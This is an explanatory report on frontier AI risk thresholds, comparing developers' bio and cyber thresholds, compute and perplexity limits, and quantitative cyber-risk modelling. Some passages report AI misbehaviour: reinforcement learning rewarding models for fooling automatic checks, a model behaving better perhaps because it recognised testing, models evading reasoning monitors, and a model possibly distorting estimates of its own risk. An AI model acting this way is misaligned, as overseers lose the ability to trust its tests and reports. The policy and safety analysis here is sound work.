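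Cyber tests can overstate a model's ability to carry out real attacks. Evaluators often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. The Forum points out that these exercises give the model a definite goal, which a real attacker may lack, and that solutions to some were public when developers trained their models. Larger exercises simulate a whole network, but usually without defenders trying to stop the attack. Developers also give their models different tools and instructions, so scores from different companies are hard to compare.

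The choice of tools in evaluations is becoming more important. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says that connecting AI agents (models that plan and carry out long tasks themselves) to specialised biological software may create capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either one alone. A threshold that applies to the model alone can therefore miss what the combination people will use can do. A standard would have to list the tools that evaluators must connect, and somebody would have to update the list.

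For both biology and cyber, the Forum advises developers to use several evaluations together to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because one result is unlikely to settle it. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. This is reasonable scientific advice, but it removes much of the appeal of capability thresholds. The British government's 2023 guide asked that different observers with the same information agree on whether a threshold had been met. Under the Forum's approach, two competent panels could weigh the same mixed results differently and reach opposite conclusions.

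### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. The table compares its chemical and biological thresholds with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as the Forum recorded them in May 2025 for biology and January 2026 for cyber. Google DeepMind's biology entry comes from the second version of its framework, which has since been replaced by a third.

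| Threshold and date of wording | Who acts | What the model makes possible | Baseline named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Obtaining and deploying a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons (July 2026) | A well-resourced team | Work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Best AI models of 2023 |
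| OpenAI, biology, High (May 2025) | "Novices" with basic relevant training | Creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical (May 2025) | An expert, or the model with equipment and no human intervention | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the full process of making a regulated or new one | None |
| Google DeepMind, biology (May 2025) | An actor with few resources | A substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | None |
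| OpenAI, cyber, High (January 2026) | Anyone using the model | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical (January 2026) | The model, given at most a high-level goal | New ways of attacking well-defended targets, or working attacks on unknown flaws in many critical systems | None |
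| Google DeepMind, cyber (January 2026) | Not stated | High-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, though in January 2026 the Forum still listed one for the company, on significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks. The policy has four thresholds: the two in the table, one for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one for automating research. Anthropic says the policy does not cover every risk the company considers important and that other policies address some of those it leaves out. Still, as of December 2026, the three companies' main safety policies do not set limits on the same dangers.

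The Forum classes the cyber thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as capability thresholds and Meta's as outcome thresholds, but the wording of Google DeepMind's threshold does not fit this division well. OpenAI's Critical level describes a capability that evaluators could test by having the model attack well-defended systems. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm. Testing the model alone cannot show whether it has crossed this threshold, because someone also has to estimate how many attackers there will be and how much damage they will do. This makes the threshold closer to a risk tolerance, although it does not specify a numerical limit.

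Meta's first cyber threshold, by contrast, is worded as an ability to break automatically into a company network that follows best security practice. It is outcome-based because of how Meta applies it. The Forum explains that Meta rates a model by its potential to enable a catastrophic scenario in the planned deployment, which may mean keeping the model closed, releasing it to a limited group or letting anyone download it. Meta's approach could therefore distinguish between the two plans for Heron, the invented biology model.

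Another of Meta's thresholds concerns finding and exploiting critical flaws in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". Whether a model meets it depends partly on the defenders. If they start using equally good models to repair their own systems, a model that was over the threshold in January could be under it in June without having changed. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, but it is awkward for a standard because the developer would have to keep assessing outside defenses as well as its own model.

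Words such as "hardened" and "best practice" cause a similar problem. The Forum found little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. An evaluator who picks weakly defended targets will find that a model crosses OpenAI's High threshold sooner than an evaluator who picks well-defended ones would.

### Significant help, read literally

Before Anthropic reworded its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes like COVID-19. In April, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The company then conceded that "under a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help by increasing the teams' general productivity.

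The literal reading is reasonable. A model that summarises papers and suggests experiments saves time for any research team, including a malicious one, and most people would call it significant help if it saved a great deal of time. On this reading, the threshold had stopped separating dangerous models from ordinary ones, and a regulator enforcing the text as written would have had to require the strongest safeguards for much of the industry.

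Anthropic said it had meant a much larger change in what a team could do, comparable to having constant access to a world-leading expert. It asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model. They generally found it fast and wide-ranging, but overconfident and poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones. In a separate trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible plans.

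These results support Anthropic's distinction between doing familiar work faster and doing work that was previously out of reach, since the tests found much more of the first than of the second. The interpretation also had a precedent in an earlier version of the policy, which described raising a team of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed programme. But Anthropic settled what its threshold meant while deciding whether its own new model had crossed it, and an outsider who read the published wording literally would have reached the opposite conclusion.

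On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its log of changes. The threshold now requires a more specific kind of help from a model, which must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. The policy gives the example of a team that has millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes, but would otherwise have to recruit specialists who number in the hundreds worldwide. The threshold also covers somewhat less severe disasters than before, since it now includes weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse, rather than only those far worse.

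This is a clear improvement on "significantly help" because it specifies the actor and the baseline and describes the help in terms that experts can test. But it leaves out help to teams that already have the expertise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers the replacement of scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that, because a model could help an expert team reach its goal much sooner without replacing anyone. In April, Anthropic itself said it was uncertain how much Mythos Preview might speed up such teams.

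Mowshowitz also expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it in a way that looks harmless. In a voluntary policy, that may be better than following bad wording to the letter. But under a consensus standard, someone other than the developer should rule on unclear wording, and a revision should not apply to a model whose test results the developer has already seen. Otherwise, a developer could change the threshold after learning that its model had crossed it.

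Applying a threshold still requires judgement, even when it is better worded. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and people's opinions. It found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed even the lower threshold, which covers known weapons, and applied the safeguards anyway. Anthropic judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.1, like Mythos Preview, was below the upper threshold. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, that finding depends mostly on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Replacing one of those three could change the result.

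### Warning levels below the limit

A developer can act before it is sure whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* observes that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to its Mythos and Fable 5 models although it judged both models to be below the novel-weapons threshold. The paper proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks to developing a weapon. Experts may find it easier to agree that a model has removed two of five bottlenecks than that it can replace a leading specialist. The company would also have written down in advance what to do when it is unsure, instead of improvising as it does now.

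Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework in 2025 that sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. A red line marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory applied the framework to leading models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and found that none had crossed a red line. None had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most had crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results cover models from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026.

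*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes thresholds for eight kinds of risk. These include weapons and cyberattacks, as well as discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, which most company thresholds leave out. The paper recommends aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data on the risks are scarce and capabilities change quickly. The history of Anthropic's wording gives this advice some support, since a flawed threshold that people could read and criticise led to a better one within weeks. However, the company had a release at stake because the old threshold was too easy to cross, and it would not have had that reason to look again if the threshold had been too hard to cross.

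## Thresholds on general capability: compute and perplexity

A threshold on a dangerous skill works only if somebody has thought of the skill and built a test for it. Thresholds on general capability avoid this problem by measuring how powerful a model is overall. The most established kind counts the arithmetic operations used in training. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another kind, which measures how well a model predicts text. Within two weeks, Anthropic replied that this measure would make a poor limit on its own.

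### Counting operations

A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have decimal points. Developers often estimate the number of operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

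That is just over the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The same model's training took well under 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

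These thresholds determine which models the law covers. A model above the threshold brings its developer extra duties, but it can still go on sale and is not presumed unsafe. Similarly, a tax authority might audit every firm above a certain turnover without believing that large firms cheat more. A threshold used this way does not need to be precise. Setting it too low makes some developers of harmless models do unnecessary paperwork, but setting it too high may let a dangerous model escape scrutiny altogether. The second error is usually worse, so lawmakers have a good reason to err on the low side.

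A threshold used to determine what is safe has to be more accurate, because a developer that reaches it must stop or add protections. Compute is too imprecise a measure for that, as the hypothetical example of Heron, a biology model, showed.

Even for deciding who is covered, the count of training operations depends on an assumption that *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described as weakening. Frontier AI laws largely assume that developers get more capable models by scaling up pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. By early 2025, companies were also improving their models by letting them reason for longer before answering. That computation happens when people use the model, so the count leaves it out.

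### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. The models below 10²⁶ included some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training.

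Kaplan argues that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a law that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would not cover it. Kaplan thinks a developer could eventually stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶, even without limiting the speed of its research.

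However, Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If so, a law could still cover the company because of those models, but any rule that applies model by model would miss its other models. A rival that trained only efficient models could avoid the law entirely.

Anthropic has called since June for lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵, 机器之心 reports. At the hypothetical threefold yearly improvement, this would offset about two years of progress. Lawmakers could instead count all the computation a company uses for research, which would be harder to keep small than the computation for a single run. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments and for generating training data.

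The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov answers that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has established.

### What perplexity measures

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity measures how poorly these probabilities predict the actual text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. The perplexity is the inverse of this mean, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

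Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the loss tracks something fundamental, because the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a very good predictor on a huge amount of data, and other methods make use of what the predictor has learned. The loss might therefore show that a model has become more capable before anyone knows which new skills to test. Ordinary tests also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. Developers can measure the loss before the later stages of training begin.

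### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

With the essay, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the independent evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the models' training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

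Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be. The essay proposes "common limits", set using perplexity and other measurements. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, under which developers would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". The example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

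A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the broader case in "People must remain in control of the future". They want evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that laboratories would need safeguards in place before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) says the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

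Unlike the compute thresholds in law, this would limit what developers may build. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company set capability thresholds based on how much harm it will tolerate. Pachocki argues instead that something important will probably appear below 0.70, that nobody can say what, and that developers should therefore agree on what they need in place before they get there. That is a sensible reason to stop somewhere, but a weak one for choosing any particular number. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

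Perplexity is also an odd measure of how smart AI is relative to people. Even fairly weak language models predict text better than people do, so no point on the scale usefully marks human ability.

### What the measure misses

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own losses and called loss "an excellent research tool". Kaplan's first objection to using loss as a limit is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code.

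The table compares the losses OpenAI published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many tests into one number, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can score a model from any subset of those tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
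| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually shows the least it can do, but not the most. Loss also missed differences in capability at Anthropic, where three successive Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

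This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, though Pachocki did propose using other measurements too. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on loss would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models predict text equally well, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. If the same holds for the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and points out that halving the speed would still be better than doing nothing. The true effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

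The relation between loss and ability also seems to change over time. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores have not sped up nearly as much. METR has since suggested a possible explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use long outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Until somebody explains the gap, a further fall of 0.05 in loss could mean a large or a modest gain in ability.

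### How a developer could game it

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without harming the finished product. It might change how training winds down, add a second training goal, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to the first Z in the test text, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still excel at everything that doesn't require a Z.

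According to 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's argument, a capability score is harder to fake downward than pretraining loss. Customers do not buy a model for its pretraining loss, but they notice if it writes bad code. To get a lower capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors would have a better chance of catching the lie.

### What it would push laboratories to do

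The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would lead laboratories to train smaller predictors and apply much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, so if a coding exercise accidentally rewards a model for fooling the automatic checks, more training makes the model better at fooling them. Anthropic runs thousands of these exercises, and a flaw in one can be enough to cause trouble.

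As evidence, Kaplan gives the scores of four recent Claude models in an automated search for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretraining, at 2.67. Four models from one company are limited evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to show signs of recognising that it was being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better. Kaplan acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary.

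OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a model with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan concedes that both companies have seen early signs of monitoring becoming harder, but answers that the monitoring models will improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. However, a developer can calculate the index only after the later training that Kaplan considers risky. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, would instead test what a model does with access to real tools, a kind of testing that capability thresholds already need.

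### Comparing one laboratory with another

On Anthropic's scale, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in 2023, and the company's best unreleased model reached 0.225 in November 2026. Taken literally, a common limit of 0.70 would rule out every model on Anthropic's curve, including Claude 1. The scales differ because each company tests on its own private code and divides text into tokens in its own way.

Suppose a second laboratory's model gives the three-token text from the earlier example the same overall probability, 1/64, but splits it into six tokens. Its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2, and its loss is 0.69, half the first laboratory's loss for an equally good prediction. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, and Ivanov made a similar correction for the open models.

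Choosing a common text is harder. Laboratories that have a copy can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and keeping it secret requires somebody independent to hold it and run the tests. Mowshowitz thinks figures from different laboratories need not be comparable at first, because the trend within one company's models matters most. That would be enough for tracking progress, but a limit would then depend on each company measuring itself on its own scale.

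OpenAI's two essays do not name an outside verifier, as The Rupture Brief points out. Pachocki also leaves the first limit, and exactly what developers must achieve before passing it, to a future industry standard. The range from 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast of where new capabilities may appear, not a limit OpenAI has proposed. There may be little time to settle these questions. If OpenAI's unreleased models keep improving at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, about 0.156 a year, they will reach 0.70 around February 2027. But the pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then benefited from two years of research all at once.

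## From a risk tolerance to measurable indicators

An auditor can check how an AI model scores on a test and how often its safeguards fail, but cannot check a limit of ten expected deaths a year by counting deaths, because the limit is meant to prompt action before anybody dies. Turning that limit into limits on test scores and failure rates requires a risk model, which is a description of how the harm would come about with an estimate of how likely each part of it is.

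### Paired limits on capabilities and safeguards

SaferAI's paper *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn a risk tolerance into measurable indicators. The developer first sets the tolerance, ideally as a probability multiplied by a severity over a stated period. If nobody can quantify the severity, the developer can describe a scenario and cap its probability. The paper's example is a chance of at most 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This presumably illustrates the form of a tolerance and not a sensible level for one.

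The developer then uses a risk model to derive limits in pairs. One limit applies to a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a test score. The other applies to a key control indicator, a measure of how well a safeguard works, such as the number of conversations a month in which users trick the AI model into ignoring its restrictions. Once an AI model reaches the limit on the risk indicator, its safeguards must meet the limit on the control indicator. If they can't, the developer pauses development until they can.

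Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of such a pair. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, its developer must maintain "cyber security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the model. This is meant to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year. An auditor could run Cybench and inspect the security without estimating that chance. But the audit would be worth little if the risk model used to pair 60 per cent with level 3 were wrong, and Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that such links are still hard to establish.

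The example also shows how easily a pair can omit a risk, since protection against theft does not stop a paying customer from using the model to attack a bank. The full framework includes controls on use as well as theft. For models that could cause harm themselves, it also includes positive evidence that they won't, though according to the paper, nobody had demonstrated a way to provide strong evidence of this by early 2025. A complete standard would therefore need several control limits for each test score.

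The tolerance, the capability limit and the safeguard limit depend on each other, so fixing any two determines the third. If two developers accept the same risk, the one with weaker safeguards has to stop at a lower test score. Linking the three limits in this way is an advantage over using a capability threshold alone, which stays the same however good the safeguards are and gives a developer no way to work out how much protection is enough.

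### A small example

Suppose that criminals try to shut down hospitals' computers 20 times a year, and that each successful attack leads to 8 deaths (these figures are invented). An attack has four steps: breaking in, taking control of the network, avoiding detection and disabling the systems. Each step succeeds half the time, provided the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole attack therefore succeeds 6.25 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Expected harm is 20 × 0.0625 × 8, or 10 deaths a year.

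A new model then raises the success rate of the first step to 90 per cent. The overall chance of success becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 11.25 per cent, which is 1.8 times as high as before. Expected deaths rise from 10 to 18, an increase of 8. If the tolerance is only 5 additional deaths, the safeguards have to prevent at least three in eight attackers from getting the model's help.

Experts have picked hacking exercises that a model could solve only if it were good enough to raise the success rate of break-ins to 90 per cent. If the model solves them in the auditor's test, the auditor hires people to try to get the same help from the version on sale. The developer complies if the safeguards stop at least three in eight of these people.

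This answer changes a lot if the model helps with more than one step. If it raises the chance of success at all four steps to 90 per cent, the attack works 65.6 per cent of the time, more than ten times as often as before. The model then adds about 95 deaths a year, and the safeguards have to stop about 95 per cent of attackers. A developer that had tested only for help with breaking in would have made its safeguards far too weak.

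Real AI models probably improve at several steps together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that a model useful for writing malware is likely to be useful for hiding it as well. Most current risk models nevertheless treat their factors as independent, partly because modeling the dependencies is so much work. The number of pairs that might be related grows from ten with five factors to 45 with ten factors.

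The success rates of the steps can also be linked because the steps share a target. Suppose each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time at the half of hospitals with weak security and 10 per cent of the time at the half with strong security. The average for each step is still 50 per cent, but the whole attack succeeds 32.8 per cent of the time, because most attacks on hospitals with weak security succeed at every step. The table shows how this and other changes affect the result when a model raises the first step's success rate to 90 per cent.

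| How attacks work | Success without the model | Success with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route with four steps, all hospitals alike | 6.25% | 11.25% | 1.8 times |
| Two independent routes like this one; attackers try both, and the model helps with one | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.4 times |
| Attackers can try only one route, and a different one already works 20% of the time | 20% | 20% | None |
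| One route, half the hospitals weak and half strong | 32.81% | 32.85% | Almost none |

For the two routes, the chance of success is one minus the chance that both fail. In the last row the model makes almost no difference, because attackers could already break into the weak hospitals, and the strong ones still stop them at later steps. The average success rate of each step is the same in the first and last rows, so an expert who knew only the averages could not tell whether the model nearly doubled the danger or barely changed it.

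Multiplication still gives the right answer if experts estimate each step only for attacks that have reached it. In the mixed case, the second step works 82 per cent of the time after a successful break-in, because most of the hospitals broken into are weak. But people asked about the second step may well think of an average hospital and answer 50 per cent.

### Murray and colleagues' six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), also from SaferAI, turns this kind of arithmetic into a six-step method.

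They first choose scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard cybersecurity lists give 560 combinations, so they keep a small number of plausible ones that represent common attacks and in which AI could make a difference. They then break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.

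The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI, from incident reports, past cases and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one of them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch gross errors, but the team tested only one reviewer, and the test could not detect mistakes shared by the reviewer and the team.

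Fourth, they choose key risk indicators, mostly benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), because anyone can run these cheaply on each new model. Trials with human participants provide better evidence but are expensive and quickly go out of date. The best models must still score well below the maximum on any benchmark they choose.

The fifth step, estimating uplift, relates test performance to risk. The team asks experts to suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and to estimate each factor in the scenario if attackers had that model. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve of risk against test performance. A developer can then set the indicator's limit at the test performance where the curve crosses the developer's risk tolerance.

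In one form of expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgments where data are scarce, experts first answer alone. For each factor, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and revise them individually. This procedure should reduce overconfidence, but a single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

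Finally, they combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the ranges that expert gave, and calculates the total harm. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so the simulation includes the possibility that a pessimist is right about every factor.

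The method probably underestimates rare disasters. This is its worst limitation for a standard on catastrophic risk, because a tolerance for frontier AI is mainly about such events. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average harm, not how bad the worst event could be. When a few enormous events cause most of the harm, the estimated total will tend to be too low, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those events separately.

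### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray et al., 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to espionage by the most capable states. The indicators were Cybench and BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws. The paper compared the baseline with the best AI systems of October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. At the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of Cybench, already close to the limit in the fictional example from February.

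The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the uplift. They covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals steal and lock the company's data and demand payment. Even this one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

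The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, where it could compare their estimates with the humans'. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 per cent away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. Because the factors are multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated estimates also expressed less uncertainty than the human ones.

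It is hard to know which group to believe. One human expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable model. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed, and a more capable system might have reasons to distort its answers. A developer that used its own model to judge that model's risk would also have a conflict of interest.

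With the AI of 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur's invoice fraud. It was significantly higher still with the hypothetical system. In some scenarios AI raised risk mainly by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making attacks more successful or more damaging, so a test of attacking skill alone would miss part of the effect.

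In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated risk fell. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers more than help them. But part of the fall seems to be an artifact of the method. The baseline ranges allowed for rare, very large losses, which raise the average, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that left those losses out. The average can therefore fall even if AI has not reduced the actual risk.

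Barrett and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts, which gave much lower totals than humans did in the one case that allowed a comparison. The results are also more than a year old, and today's models are far more capable than those the team called state of the art.

Another gap for a standard is that the calculations assume attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, on the grounds that determined people can usually get past the safeguards. They therefore connect test scores to harm but leave out the control indicators, the other half of each pair in the framework from Campos and colleagues. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, as the hospital example did with its three in eight, but someone still has to estimate that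 factor for real safeguards.

The calculations also leave out any improvement in defences. Jackson and colleagues describe an alternative approach that includes defences in the risk model by using a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events make which others more likely. This handles linked steps better than simple multiplication does, but experts may have to supply exponentially more probabilities as the network grows.

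### Estimates in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on methods that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how failures lead to accidents. Its method requires less precision than that of Murray and colleagues but aims for broader coverage. An assessor places the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands, each typically spanning an order of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A software tool then combines the results into a report card.

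Murray and colleagues study a few chosen scenarios closely. Wisakanto and colleagues instead work through the features of the system, including what it can do, what it knows, which tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor traces paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would allow them. This should reveal dangers that a list of familiar attacks would miss, including harm from a system's incompetence. Murray and colleagues object that this method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from.

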